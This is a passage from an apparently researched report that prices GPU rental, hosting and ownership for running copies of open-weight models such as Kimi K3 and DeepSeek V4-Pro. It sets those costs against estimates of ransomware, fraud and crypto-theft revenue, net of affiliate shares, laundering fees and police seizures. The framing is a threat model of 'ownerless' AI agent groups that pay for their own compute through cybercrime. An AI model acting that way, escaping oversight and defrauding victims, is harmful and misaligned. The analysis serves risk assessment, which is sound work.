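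Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives still higher medians for November 2026, at $3.92 an hour for an H100 on demand and $3.26 for one reserved in advance. Sarı collects public listings, while SemiAnalysis surveys buyers and sellers about negotiated contracts, so the difference between $2.35 and $3.26 is only a rough guide to how much prices changed. At $3.26 an hour, the V4-Pro training run that came to $26 million in the previous section would cost about $36 million.

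For the newest chips, Sarı gives a median of $5.45, up from $2.12 in October 2024. The group contains four chips: the RTX 5090 at $0.72, the MI300X at $2.92, the B200 at $7.99 and the B300 at $9.32. The median is the midpoint between the MI300X and the B200, so it isn't the price of any of the four. Some of the increase must come from expensive chips joining the group, since the B300 did not exist in October 2024. Still, $5.45 happens to be a reasonable price for running K3, because the median for a B300 reserved in advance is $5.02. Renting one by the hour with no commitment costs $9.32.

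Quotes for the same chip can differ several times over. In early November, Sarı found the H200 listed at anything from $2.09 an hour at Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. Several things are mixed up in that range:

- Commitment. A customer who signs for a year pays less per hour but, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, typically pays a quarter of the total in advance. Spot capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice, costs a little over half the on-demand price.
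- What comes with the chip. Listings differ in processor, memory, storage and region, and above all in networking. A lone chip with a slow connection may be a bargain for a small model and useless for K3, whose parts exchange data constantly.
- Whether anyone pays the listed price. Most of the market runs on private contracts. Providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises the chips sell out while the price stays put.

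The last of these happened in early 2026. SemiAnalysis's composite H100 index barely moved between October 2025, when it was $2.84, and March 2026, when it was $2.80. But one-year contract prices had risen by almost 40%, and on-demand H100s had been sold out since February.

Older chips usually cost more for the same work, at least with large models, even though they rent for less. An H200 rents for about half as much as a B300. Yet SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* shows an H200 processing 70 tokens a second with K3, compared with 11,814 for a GB300 (a B300 paired with Nvidia's own processor), when each copy writes about 107 tokens a second. The gap is smaller for V4-Pro, where Nvidia reports 1.4 agents per H200 and 57.5 per GB300. Some of that gap comes from tuning. Nvidia tuned the GB300 for the test itself, whereas Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026)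 warns that Artificial Analysis staff set up the H200 and that better tuning might help, though it is unlikely to make up a factor of forty.

### The price of one copy

The calculation is short:

$$\text{cost per copy-hour} = \frac{\text{number of chips} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}}{\text{number of copies}}$$

Sixty-four chips at $5.45 an hour each cost $349 an hour, or $3.1 million a year. If 200 copies shared them, each copy would cost $1.74 an hour, or about $15,000 a year.

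The figure of 200 agents was a guess, but a measurement can now replace it. vLLM (2026), which develops widely used open-source software for running models, tested K3 on AgentX and served 48 agents at once on 16 GB300s. At least nine times in ten, an agent got 62.7 tokens a second or more. Four such groups would serve 192 agents on 64 chips, which is close to the original guess. The table shows the cost at the measured load, half that load and double it, first at $5.45 and then at the B300's on-demand price.

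| Copies of K3 on 64 chips | Per hour at $5.45 | Per year at $5.45 | Per year at $9.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | $3.63 | $31,800 | $54,400 |
| 192 | $1.82 | $15,900 | $27,200 |
| 384 | $0.91 | $8,000 | $13,600 |

The bottom row makes the economics look slightly better than they are, because doubling the load halves the cost of each copy but also makes each copy slower. On B200s, slowing the copies from 50 tokens a second to 30 cut the cost per token by about a third, and 384 copies would probably have to run even slower.

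Other open-weight models are much cheaper to run. vLLM served 256 agents on 12 GB300s with V4-Pro, or 26 cents an hour for each copy ($2,200 a year). MiniMax M3, with 428 billion parameters, ran 24 agents on two B300s, or 45 cents an hour for each copy ($4,000 a year). V4-Pro costs less despite having almost four times as many parameters because DeepSeek designed it to need far less cache, a tenth as much as V3.2 with a million tokens of context, so more agents fit on each GPU. M3's agents also ran somewhat faster. Segerie's estimate of a dollar an hour now lies between the costs of V4-Pro and K3.

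V4-Flash should be cheaper still, though by an uncertain amount. If the cost per copy is proportional to active parameters, a copy of V4-Flash would cost 7 cents an hour, or $600 a year. If it is proportional to DeepSeek's launch prices, when Flash cost about a twelfth as much as Pro, a copy would cost closer to $200 a year. In either case, the main expense for a small group of agents would be the first chip. One B300 costs between $44,000 and $82,000 a year, depending on commitment, while the 16 chips in vLLM's test of K3 would cost $760,000 a year even at $5.45 per chip-hour.

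Better software is pushing these figures down while rents push them up. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) followed V4-Pro for six weeks after its release in April and reports that output per unit of electricity rose by about two-thirds on the same B200s. K3 improved just as quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports 8,047 tokens a second for a GB300 in August, and vLLM reached 11,800 in early September at a similar speed per agent. In November, doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reported three times vLLM's peak throughput for DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash, though doubleAI was promoting its own product.

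New hardware may matter more. Koparkar (2026) reports in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, cuts the cost of a token by up to 35 times compared with the GB300. Koparkar works for Nvidia, and the figure is probably for the most favourable case. Renters will see little of the saving while chips are scarce, because owners can charge more for a better chip. But if a tenth of that improvement reaches renters, running a copy of K3 would cost $4,500 a year.

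### From a thousand copies to a hundred thousand

Above a few hundred copies, the bill grows in proportion to the number of copies. The table uses a price of $5.45 per chip-hour and the loads that vLLM measured. At the B300's on-demand price, every bill would be 1.7 times as large.

| Copies | Chips for K3 | Yearly bill for K3 | Chips for V4-Pro | Yearly bill for V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | $16 million | 47 | $2.2 million |
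| 10,000 | 3,300 | $160 million | 470 | $22 million |
| 100,000 | 33,000 | $1.6 billion | 4,700 | $220 million |

Running 10,000 copies of K3 for a year costs about as much as all the R&D compute behind a model like V4-Pro. A group of agents that could afford to train such a model could therefore run the copies instead, and the copies would have a chance of covering their own costs from the first day.

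The agents would be unusual customers at the scale in the bottom row. According to SemiAnalysis, AI developers sign most contracts for 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s, and the terms are typically four or five years. One-year contracts also require cash upfront. For 1,000 copies of K3, paying a quarter of the bill in advance would take $4 million.

### Renting, buying or paying per token

An agent that doesn't want to rent chips could buy them or pay someone else to run the model. Buying costs the least per hour for anyone who can keep the chips fully used. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T* estimates that a GB300 costs a large cloud company $2.31 an hour to own and operate. At vLLM's load, that comes to 77 cents an hour for each copy of K3.

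vLLM calculated that sending the same tokens to Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 5 would cost $538 an hour for the 48 agents, or $11.21 per agent. That figure includes the discount on cached input and assumes that the cache never fails, an assumption that favours Opus. Moonshot AI's launch prices for K3 were $0.30 per million tokens of cached input, $3 for fresh input and $15 for output. Each is three-fifths of the Opus price that vLLM used, so hosted K3 would cost $6.73 per agent per hour.

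| Way of paying | Cost per copy-hour | Cost per copy-year |
|---|---|---|
| K3 on chips a large cloud company owns | $0.77 | $6,700 |
| K3 on chips rented at $5.45 | $1.82 | $15,900 |
| K3 on B300s rented on demand | $3.11 | $27,200 |
| K3, hosted by Moonshot AI | $6.73 | $58,900 |
| Claude Opus 5, hosted by Anthropic | $11.21 | $98,200 |

The newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has narrowed the gap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists prices of $2 for input and $10 for output, a third below K3's. If the price of cached input also fell by a third, a copy of K3.1 Pro would cost about $4.50 an hour.

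Renting chips is cheaper than using a hosted model only if a group runs enough copies to use the chips' capacity. Sixteen chips at $5.45 an hour each cost $87 an hour, which would pay for 13 copies of hosted K3 or 19 of hosted K3.1 Pro. A smaller group would spend less by paying per token, and it would pay nothing while its agents were idle. It would make sense for a growing group to start with a hosted model and rent chips later.

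Hosted V4-Pro, however, can be cheaper than running the model on rented chips. The AI Security Institute's figure is low, at $1.19 per 100 million tokens, and each of vLLM's agents used 14 million tokens an hour. At that price, hosted V4-Pro would cost 17 cents an hour, compared with 26 cents on rented chips and 11 cents for a large owner. This assumes that the Institute's agents reused their history about as much as vLLM's did, which seems fair because Opus comes to about $80 per 100 million tokens in one case and $85 in the other.

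Buying chips costs much more upfront than renting them. SemiAnalysis' figures for large contracts imply that one gigawatt powers about 480,000 GB300s. Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, or roughly $79,000 per chip, including its share of the building and power supply. At that price, enough chips for 1,000 copies of K3 would cost about $26 million. Renting a chip at $5.45 an hour costs about $48,000 a year, while operating an owned one costs about $2,000, so the purchase would pay for itself in 21 months.

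Twenty-one months is long enough in this market that newer hardware such as Vera Rubin could make a buyer's chips uncompetitive before then. A small buyer would also pay more than a cloud company does for chips, electricity and credit. Ownerless agents would also have to hire people to install the machines and keep them at an address the police could visit. For these agents, the cost of owning chips is mainly useful as a lower bound on how far rents could fall if supply caught up with demand.

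### Why a copy is not a worker

A copy of K3 costs $15,900 a year, less than most employees, and works 8,760 hours, more than four times as many as someone with a full-time job. But an hour of a copy's time isn't much like an hour of a person's, so 1,000 copies aren't equivalent to 4,000 employees. By vLLM's figures, an agent makes very roughly 100 requests an hour, reads 14 million tokens (nearly all of them its own history, reread) and writes about 44,000. It can finish a programmer's day of work in a morning and then fail to fill in a form that an office junior would find easy.

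What counts is the cost of a finished job. If an agent keeps trying until it succeeds, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{cost per hour} \times \text{hours per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

Suppose an attempt takes K3 two hours and costs $3.63. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports scores of 41.0% on APEX-Agents, a test of professional work, and 30.8% on AutomationBench, a test of business automation. If those scores are treated as success rates, a finished job costs $8.86 on APEX-Agents and $11.80 on AutomationBench.

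Real jobs will often cost more than this. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, and an agent can spend any amount of money on those without completing them. The formula also assumes that the agent notices when it has failed. If it doesn't, it delivers bad work and the client refuses to pay.

A cheap copy can therefore be poor value. In the same Moonshot AI table, GLM-5.2 scored 35.6% on APEX-Agents and 12.9% on AutomationBench. If attempts took equally long, it would be worth paying up to 15% more for K3 than for GLM-5.2 on work like APEX-Agents, and up to 2.4 times as much on work like AutomationBench. V4-Pro costs a seventh as much to run as K3, so it would be better value on any task where it succeeds more than a seventh as often, provided that failed attempts do no harm. In crime, failed attempts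 often would do harm, because they can alert the victim.

The number of tokens a job takes matters as much as the success rate. Koparkar cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Models also differ in how long they reason before acting, and K3 reasons for as long as it can by default. A model that needs twice as many tokens for the same job costs about twice as much, even at the same price per token or per hour.

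Long jobs are worse than that, because an agent rereads its history at every step. If each step adds $d$ tokens, an agent that takes $n$ steps reads

$$d + 2d + \dots + nd = \frac{d\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in all. With 2,000 tokens a step, a job of 100 steps involves reading 10 million tokens, and one of 200 steps involves 40 million. At K3's launch price for cached input, the reading alone costs $3 for the shorter job and $12 for the longer one. Agents can limit the growth by summarising their history from time to time, at the risk of losing a detail that they need later.

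## How much criminals take in, and how the figures are made

Running a thousand copies of Kimi K3 costs about $16 million a year, and developing a model like DeepSeek V4-Pro costs roughly $150–290 million. Online criminals together take in many times as much each year. But many separate groups share the money, and a lot of the published figures measure something other than what criminals receive.

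The best figures for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and for stolen cryptocurrency come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Its report *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) put ransom payments in 2025 at $820 million. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports the company's estimate for theft. The figure for the 2023 peak in ransom payments comes from MEXC's *On-chain Ransomware Payments Declined to $820 Million in 2025*.

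The main source for fraud is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which adds up the losses that victims reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). One of its largest categories is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates of what cybercrime costs, and the last two rows of the table draw on that review.

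| Type of crime | Year | Gross takings | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 2025 | $820 million | Chainalysis | Traced payments, worldwide |
| Ransomware | 2024 | $892 million | Chainalysis | The same, after revision |
| Ransomware | 2023 | About $1.2 billion | MEXC | The same |
| Cryptocurrency theft | 2025 | Over $3.4 billion | Garcia | Stolen coins, worldwide |
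| Business email compromise | 2025 | $3.0 billion | FBI | Complaints, mostly American |
| Investment scams | 2025 | $8.6 billion | FBI | Complaints, mostly American |
| Romance scams | 2025 | $929 million | FBI | Complaints, mostly American |
| Card and cheque fraud | 2025 | $283 million | FBI | Complaints, mostly American |
| Card and bank fraud | 2020 | About $10 billion | Lukosiute and colleagues | Survey answers scaled up to all American adults |
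| Scam centres | 2024 | $27–37 billion | Lukosiute and colleagues | UN estimate of workers multiplied by takings per worker |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. Scam centres in Southeast Asia, for example, run most of the cryptocurrency investment frauds that Americans report to the FBI.

### Payments traced on blockchains

A blockchain is a public record of every transfer of a cryptocurrency from one wallet (the equivalent of an account) to another, but it doesn't show who owns the wallets. Tracing firms work out which ones belong to criminals and add up what those wallets receive. A ransom paid into an unidentified wallet is missing from the total until somebody identifies the wallet, and the firm then raises its figure for the year of the payment. Chainalysis, one such firm, first put ransomware payments for 2024 at $813 million and now puts them at $892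 million. It expects its 2025 figure to rise to about $900 million as more wallets are identified.

Revisions to the estimates of ransomware payments are as large as the reported change in 2025. Chainalysis reports that payments fell 8% that year, but it compares a first estimate for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. The first estimates were $813 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025, a rise of about 1%. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* points out that revising the 2025 figure to $900 million would turn the fall into a rise of just under 1%. A revision of that size would not reverse the drop from the 2023 peak, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* notes that the 2025 total is also below those for 2020 and 2021. Payments have therefore been roughly flat for two years, below the 2023 peak, although criminals claimed 50% more attacks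 in 2025.

Traced totals usually understate criminals' income, but they can also overstate it. Tracing treats everything a criminal's wallet receives as money from victims, but criminals also pay each other. Chainalysis estimates that initial access brokers, who break into networks and sell the way in, received at least $14 million in 2025. Ransomware groups paid some of that out of their ransoms, so adding the $14 million to the $820 million would count that part twice.

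The total also depends on which wallets a firm includes. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* cites two estimates of how much Chinese money laundering networks process. Chainalysis estimates over $16 billion for 2025, and its competitor TRM Labs estimates over $100 billion. Ransoms and large thefts are probably easier to measure, because victims usually know how much they lost and where it went.

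### Victims' complaints

IC3 received just over a million complaints in 2025, with total losses of $20.9 billion. Each complaint has only one crime type, and FBI analysts adjust the loss where they think it necessary. Victims abroad accounted for less than $1.6 billion, so the total is close to reported American losses.

The share of losses missing from the complaints varies widely by type of crime. The FBI's total for ransomware is $32 million, about 4% of the payments Chainalysis traced. Geography explains part of the gap, but the FBI also calls its figure artificially low, because some organisations report an attack without giving a loss and others go straight to a field office, whose cases IC3 does not count. The gap is about as wide for card fraud, probably because most people call their bank rather than the FBI. Complaints are likely to be more complete for business email compromise,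 because the average loss is $123,000 and a company that reports quickly has some chance of getting the transfer frozen.

Growth in complaints is also hard to interpret. Reported losses to investment scams rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, mostly because the number of complaints rose from about 40,000 to 73,000. The average loss barely changed, from $115,000 to $119,000. It is unclear from the data whether there were many more victims or more of the victims complained, so criminals' income may not have grown as much as reported losses. Reported losses to business email compromise have stayed at around $3 billion a year for three years.

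The US Federal Trade Commission, which collects complaints separately from the FBI, had a total of $7.9 billion for investment scams in 2025, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*. That is close to the FBI's figure, but some victims may have complained to both agencies, so the agreement is weak confirmation, and adding the two totals could count the same money twice.

Analysts often scale the FBI's total up to the whole world:

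$$\text{world losses} = \frac{\text{reported losses}}{\text{share reported}} \times \frac{\text{world GDP}}{\text{US GDP}}$$

Lukosiute and colleagues applied this formula to the $16.6 billion that victims reported in 2024. World GDP is 3.8 times that of the United States, so the world total is about $630 billion if victims report 10% of losses and $70 billion if they report 90%. The 10% comes from the head of IC3, who said in 2016 that complaints represented only 10–12% of American victims. But the formula needs the share of money that is reported, which is probably a good deal higher, because people who lose their savings are more likely to complain than people who lose $50.

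Reported losses can also include money that no criminal received. Victims of data breaches reported losses of $435 million in 2025. Lukosiute and colleagues could not tell what transfer of money the 2024 figure represented. Such losses may be extortion payments or the cost of cleaning up after a breach.

### Surveys

A survey avoids the reporting problem by asking a random sample of people what they lost. Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), argued that the results are nevertheless close to worthless. Florêncio and Herley write the usual calculation as

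$$\text{estimate} = \frac{|X|}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} f(r_i)$$

where $|X|$ is the size of the population, $|R|$ is the number of people who answered, and $f(r_i)$ is the loss based on person $i$'s answer. The fraction in front multiplies every answer. With 1,000 respondents and a population of 200 million, each answer counts 200,000 times, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. A single unverified claim of $7,500 adds $1.5 billion.

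Such errors do not cancel out, because most respondents lost nothing and nobody can report a loss below zero, so a mistyped or invented answer nearly always pushes the total up. Florêncio and Herley found evidence that in most surveys of cybercrime, one or two answers accounted for more than half of the estimate. *Estimating the costs of consumer-facing cybercrime* (2016), a survey in six European countries, also warns that averages can overstate costs because most losses are small and a few are very large. A survey can also come out too low if it misses the few people with very large losses.

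A bigger sample helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. The $10 billion estimate for card and bank fraud comes from a survey of about 10,000 American adults (Breen and colleagues, 2022). Just over 1% of them had lost money this way, at an average of $3,546 each, or $38 for every adult in the country. The estimate is therefore based on about 108 people who lost around $380,000 in total. One more respondent with a $50,000 loss would raise it by 13%.

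Lukosiute and colleagues still prefer surveys to complaints, and scaled this one up to about $200 billion of losses to individuals worldwide. The result depends most on an adjustment for crimes the survey left out. They say the survey covered 30% of cybercrime in 2019 and 14% in 2024, but their calculation uses 30%. Using 14% would give about $440 billion. The later share reflects the growth of investment fraud, which is a reason to prefer the higher estimate, but the method is too sensitive to this one input to settle much.

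Refunds, by contrast, can make surveys understate criminals' takings. The European survey found that most victims of identity theft involving financial accounts got substantial compensation. When a bank refunds a customer, the bank bears the loss and the thief keeps the money, so estimates of criminals' takings should use losses before refunds.

### Counting scammers

Researchers estimate scam centres' revenue differently, by multiplying the number of workers by what each brings in. Many of the workers are trafficking victims, and researchers rely partly on the accounts of those who got out. The UN's estimate of $27.4–36.5 billion covers ten Southeast Asian countries, but the UN explains little about how it chose its inputs. The United States Institute of Peace arrived at $63.9 billion worldwide by assuming $350 per worker per day, a figure for which Lukosiute and colleagues could find no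 source.

Lukosiute and colleagues estimated scam centres' annual revenue in two ways and got very different results. They first used the monthly quotas of $25,000 to $50,000 that former workers have described. For 370,000 to 500,000 workers, those quotas would add up to $111–300 billion a year. But quotas are targets, and a woman who described herself as one of her boss's highest earners brought in a little over $30,000 a month. Lukosiute and colleagues then used the prices for which centres release workers or sell them to rivals, assuming that a boss would not accept less than a worker is worth. If the average worker stays a year, those prices imply $0.7–35 billion. They guess that the true figure is between $35 billion and $111 billion.

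### Why trillion-dollar totals say nothing about income

The largest numbers in circulation are estimates of what cybercrime costs society. Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, separated four quantities that such totals tend to mix up:

- Criminal revenue is the gross receipts from a crime, which is close to what gross takings means here.
- Direct losses are what victims suffer, including damage and wasted time as well as stolen money.
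- Indirect losses fall on society in general, for instance when people stop trusting online banking.
- Defence costs are what everybody spends on prevention, from antivirus software to police.

The cost to society is the sum of the last three. Criminal revenue is not added separately, and Anderson and colleagues found that it is significantly lower than direct losses alone. They give the example of a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion, over 370 times as much, on keeping spam out.

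Clayton (2020), a co-author, summarises the overall result in round numbers, with new kinds of cybercrime costing about 10 cents per person and defence about $100. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a follow-up by the same group, found much the same. The ratio of defence costs to crime costs has probably fallen since then because ransomware has grown. Coalition's *Research Redux Cybercrime* notes that the follow-up's ransomware data ended by 2017.

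Ransomware also causes more damage than it brings in for criminals. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and did an estimated $2.5 billion of damage, three times the income Chainalysis traced to all ransomware criminals worldwide that year.

Even a careful estimate of the cost of cybercrime includes a lot of money that criminals never receive. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (2021) put the cost for 2019 at 3.5 billion Australian dollars. Victims lost 1.9 billion directly and recovered 389 million of it. They spent another 597 million dealing with the consequences, and prevention cost 1.4 billion. Treating the total as criminals' income would therefore overstate that income by a factor of nearly two.

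Lukosiute and colleagues' own estimate of the total worldwide cost is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $500 billion includes $100 billion spent on defence and $125 billion that businesses spend on repairs, which leaves at most $275 billion that might have gone to criminals.

The estimates in the trillions are even further from measuring what criminals take in. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published three models with totals of $0.8 trillion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues found that the first two leave out the probability of an attack, so they measure what the world could lose if every attack succeeded. The second treats every asset as vulnerable, including cornfields. The third takes about 900 incidents that were serious enough to enter a database and assumes that every business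 in the same industry loses the same share of its revenue. Its $22.5 trillion would be more than a fifth of the world's economic output. The security company eSentire published no method for its estimate of $9.5 trillion for 2024.

A cost total can move in the opposite direction to criminals' income. If companies doubled their spending on security and criminals earned less as a result, the total cost of cybercrime could well rise.

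### What one organisation takes in

A group of ownerless agents would compete with many other criminal organisations for victims, so worldwide totals for criminal revenue are a poor guide to what it could earn. The incomes of individual existing organisations are a better guide, because each of them has had to find victims and collect the money.

North Korea has by far the largest income on record. Garcia reports that it took about 59% of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, or $2.0 billion. About three-quarters of that came from one theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. That theft made up 44% of the world total for the year. Losses were even more concentrated in January 2026, when the security firm CertiK counted $370 million, about $284 million of it from a single victim, according to Bitcoinist's *Ransomware Crooks Are Busier Than Ever —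 But Making Less Money, Researchers Say*. The average thief's income is therefore nearly meaningless, and an organisation could work for years without a large success.

Ransomware income is more evenly spread. Chainalysis cites a count of as many as 85 active extortion groups, which would average just under $10 million each from the $820 million total. The leading groups take in more. The ten most-reported kinds of ransomware accounted for half of the losses in the FBI's complaints, and if they also collected half of the $820 million, they averaged $41 million each. But these operations often share each ransom with affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with another group's ransomware for a cut, so the $41 million may be split among dozens of people who do not pool their money.

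Fraud organisations seem to reach a similar size. Indian police, working with the FBI, broke up a call-centre network in Noida whose victims had reported $48.7 million of losses. A second network, which targeted older Americans, had taken more than $40 million. Each had at least 500 known victims, who lost an average of about $80,000. These sums include only known losses and may cover more than one year.

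Scam centres may take in more. If each worker brings in $350 a day, as the Institute of Peace estimates, a compound with 1,000 workers would take in $128 million a year. That total depends on the $350 figure, which is unsourced.

### Low, middle and high figures

The estimates to carry forward are for the whole world, and they use a different rule for each kind of evidence.

For ransomware, the low figure is the traced total for 2025, the middle figure is the total Chainalysis expects after revision, and the high figure is the 2023 peak. For cryptocurrency theft, the middle figure is the 2025 total. The low figure excludes the Bybit theft, and the high figure adds a second theft of the same size.

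For business email compromise and for investment and romance scams, the low figure is the amount victims reported losing to the FBI. The middle figure multiplies that amount by 3.8 to cover the world, without adjusting for unreported losses. The high figure is three times the middle one, a factor based on comparing the FBI's total with the surveys. All losses reported to the FBI in 2025, scaled to the world, come to $79 billion. The surveys imply up to $275 billion, about three and a half times as much, but they probably overestimate losses. Investment and romance scams share a row because many investment frauds begin on dating apps, which makes the FBI's division between them somewhat arbitrary.

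The figures for scams fit the evidence from scam centres fairly well. The middle figure is at the top of the UN's range, and the high figure is close to Lukosiute and colleagues' upper limit. Scaling by GDP may overstate both, since scammers may target Americans out of proportion to the US share of the world economy.

The evidence for card and bank fraud is the weakest. British banks recorded £135 million of online card fraud in 2010, according to Anderson and colleagues. Britain had about 5% of the world economy, so scaling up gives about $4 billion worldwide. The American survey, adjusted for inflation and scaled up, gives $49 billion. The middle figure is the geometric mean of the two.

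| Gross takings per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | $0.8 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Cryptocurrency theft | $1.9 billion | $3.4 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $12 billion | $35 billion |
| Investment and romance scams | $9.6 billion | $36 billion | $110 billion |
| Card and bank fraud | $4 billion | $14 billion | $49 billion |
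| One organisation, any type of crime | $10 million | $50 million | $2.0 billion |

In the last row, the low figure is for the average extortion group, the middle one is for a leading ransomware operation or a large call-centre network, and the high one is for North Korea. The gap between $50 million and $2.0 billion is so wide because the high figure includes one exceptional theft, from Bybit. Without it, North Korea's 2025 income would have been about $500 million.

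## From gross takings to money that can be spent

A leading ransomware operation takes in roughly $50 million a year, but its operators keep only part of that. They share each ransom with affiliates, and operators or affiliates also have to pay staff, launderers and the brokers who sell access to victims' networks. Police seize some of the money, and many attacks earn nothing.

A group of ownerless agents that did every job itself would keep the affiliate's share and the broker's fee, since these are transfers from one criminal to another. It would still lose money to seizures and failed attacks. Laundering fees also go to criminals, but they should be counted with these losses because they pay for things an agent can't easily supply, such as people with bank accounts who are willing to risk prison.

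### Affiliates and access brokers

The affiliates' share is usually the largest deduction. Dmitry Khoroshev, who ran the LockBit ransomware operation, typically kept 20% of each ransom and left 80% to the affiliate, according to a Justice Department indictment. It alleges that he received at least $100 million, which implies ransoms of about $500 million.

Cable, Gray and McCoy (2024), in *Showing the Receipts*, used blockchain data to measure how ransomware affiliates and operators split ransoms. They collected 1,013 addresses that had received $917 million in likely ransoms, and looked for payments that the recipients soon divided in round proportions. LockBit and DarkSide affiliates typically kept over 80%. NetWalker affiliates kept between 50% and 95%, although public reports had put their share at 80–90%. Affiliates also tended to keep a larger share of larger ransoms, so an operator's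 income grows more slowly than the ransoms. The method misses any group that divides the money after laundering it.

Access to victims looks much cheaper. The $14 million a year traced to access brokers is 1.7% of ransom payments, though *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* warns that brokers also sell to one another and that many attacks involve no broker. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Only 28% of victims paid in 2025, so an attacker would need to buy access to between three and four victims per ransom, for about $1,570. That is less than 3% of the median ransom of nearly $60,000. Thorough control of a large company's network costs far more than the average price of access.

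Some brokers also take a share of the ransom. Aleksei Volkov, a Russian broker, charged $1,000 upfront plus a cut, according to Cyber Daily's *Russian initial access broker pleads guilty to hacking charges in US court* (2025). He received about $94,000 from one ransom and $162,000 from another, roughly a sixth of the two combined. If many brokers work this way, access costs several times what the traced payments suggest.

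### Wages and servers

The best evidence on running costs comes from Conti, a ransomware group whose internal chats leaked in February 2022. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) worked out what each Bitcoin address in the messages was for. They found $31.2 million of expenses: $21.9 million in wages, $3.8 million in reimbursements for tools and services, and $5.4 million sent to addresses that received both kinds of payment. One manager's budget listed 81 people at a total of $146,294 a month, an average of about $1,800 each, or less than $22,000 a year. Some of Conti's workers didn't know that their employer was a criminal group.

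Gray and colleagues could identify only $77.9 million of ransoms paid to Conti, which would put its expenses at 40% of takings. This cannot be right, because Conti most often kept 20% of a ransom and gave the rest to affiliates, and 20% of $77.9 million is half of what it spent. The $77.9 million most likely leaves out some of Conti's income, since Chainalysis traced $180 million to the group in 2021 alone. The expenses come from about 20 months of leaked chats and average $19 million a year, roughly 10% of Chainalysis's figure. The chats probably leave out some expenses too, but 10% is more believable than 40%.

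### What launderers charge

A chapter of Chainalysis's annual report, republished by Asia Times, estimated that more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency was laundered in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, or about $44 million a day. They would handle $100 million in less than three days, so a shortage of capacity is unlikely to stop an agent group with that much to launder.

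One reason for the growth is that the launderers have two sets of customers. Wealthy people in China want to move money abroad despite the country's capital controls, and criminals elsewhere want to get rid of money they can't explain. A launderer who matches the two can charge both, which helps keep fees down.

Prices vary with the service and with the pressure from police:

- About 3%. Two Russian-speaking networks that swapped cash for cryptocurrency often charged as little as this, according to the British National Crime Agency's *Operation Destabilise*. The head of one of them laundered over $2.3 million of suspected ransoms for the Ryuk group.
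- Up to 5%. AudiA6, a service popular with ransomware groups, advertised this fee, according to a court complaint quoted by the IRS. Customers had deposited bitcoin worth about $390 million since 2021.
- Sometimes 10–20%. Asia Times gives this as the discount on cryptocurrency that sellers openly describe as criminal. It compensates the buyer for the legal risk and the chance of losing the money.

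These are advertised prices and investigators' estimates, so what criminals actually pay may differ. Some pay very little. Cable and colleagues found that only 42% of ransom addresses sent money to mixers, which are services that obscure where cryptocurrency came from. Conti's staff sent millions of dollars to regulated exchanges that check their customers' identities, which saved on fees but made the staff easier for police to find.

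### What police seize

Seizures take a small share of the money on average. By the time of the National Crime Agency (2026) assessment, Operation Destabilise had led to seizures of over £25 million from networks that had laundered tens of billions of dollars. If the total was $20 billion, police took less than 0.2%. But most of that money was out of British police's reach, and anyone they do catch can lose a lot. One courier was sentenced to three years for helping to launder £2.2 million, and officers took more than £750,000 from his car and home, according to the National Crime Agency.

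American figures suggest a higher share. The US Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* says that its computer crime section has secured court orders since 2020 to return over $350 million to victims. That is about 7% of the $5.3 billion in ransoms that Chainalysis traced from 2020 to 2025. The comparison is loose because the $350 million includes money from other crimes but excludes what other agencies and countries recovered. A range of 2% to 10% for ransomware seems reasonable.

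If police seize an average of 5% of all ransom money, most groups may lose nothing while an unlucky few lose almost everything. According to the Justice Department, police seized $10 million of assets, including a food truck and a fishing boat, from Angelo Martino, an American who took part in BlackCat attacks.

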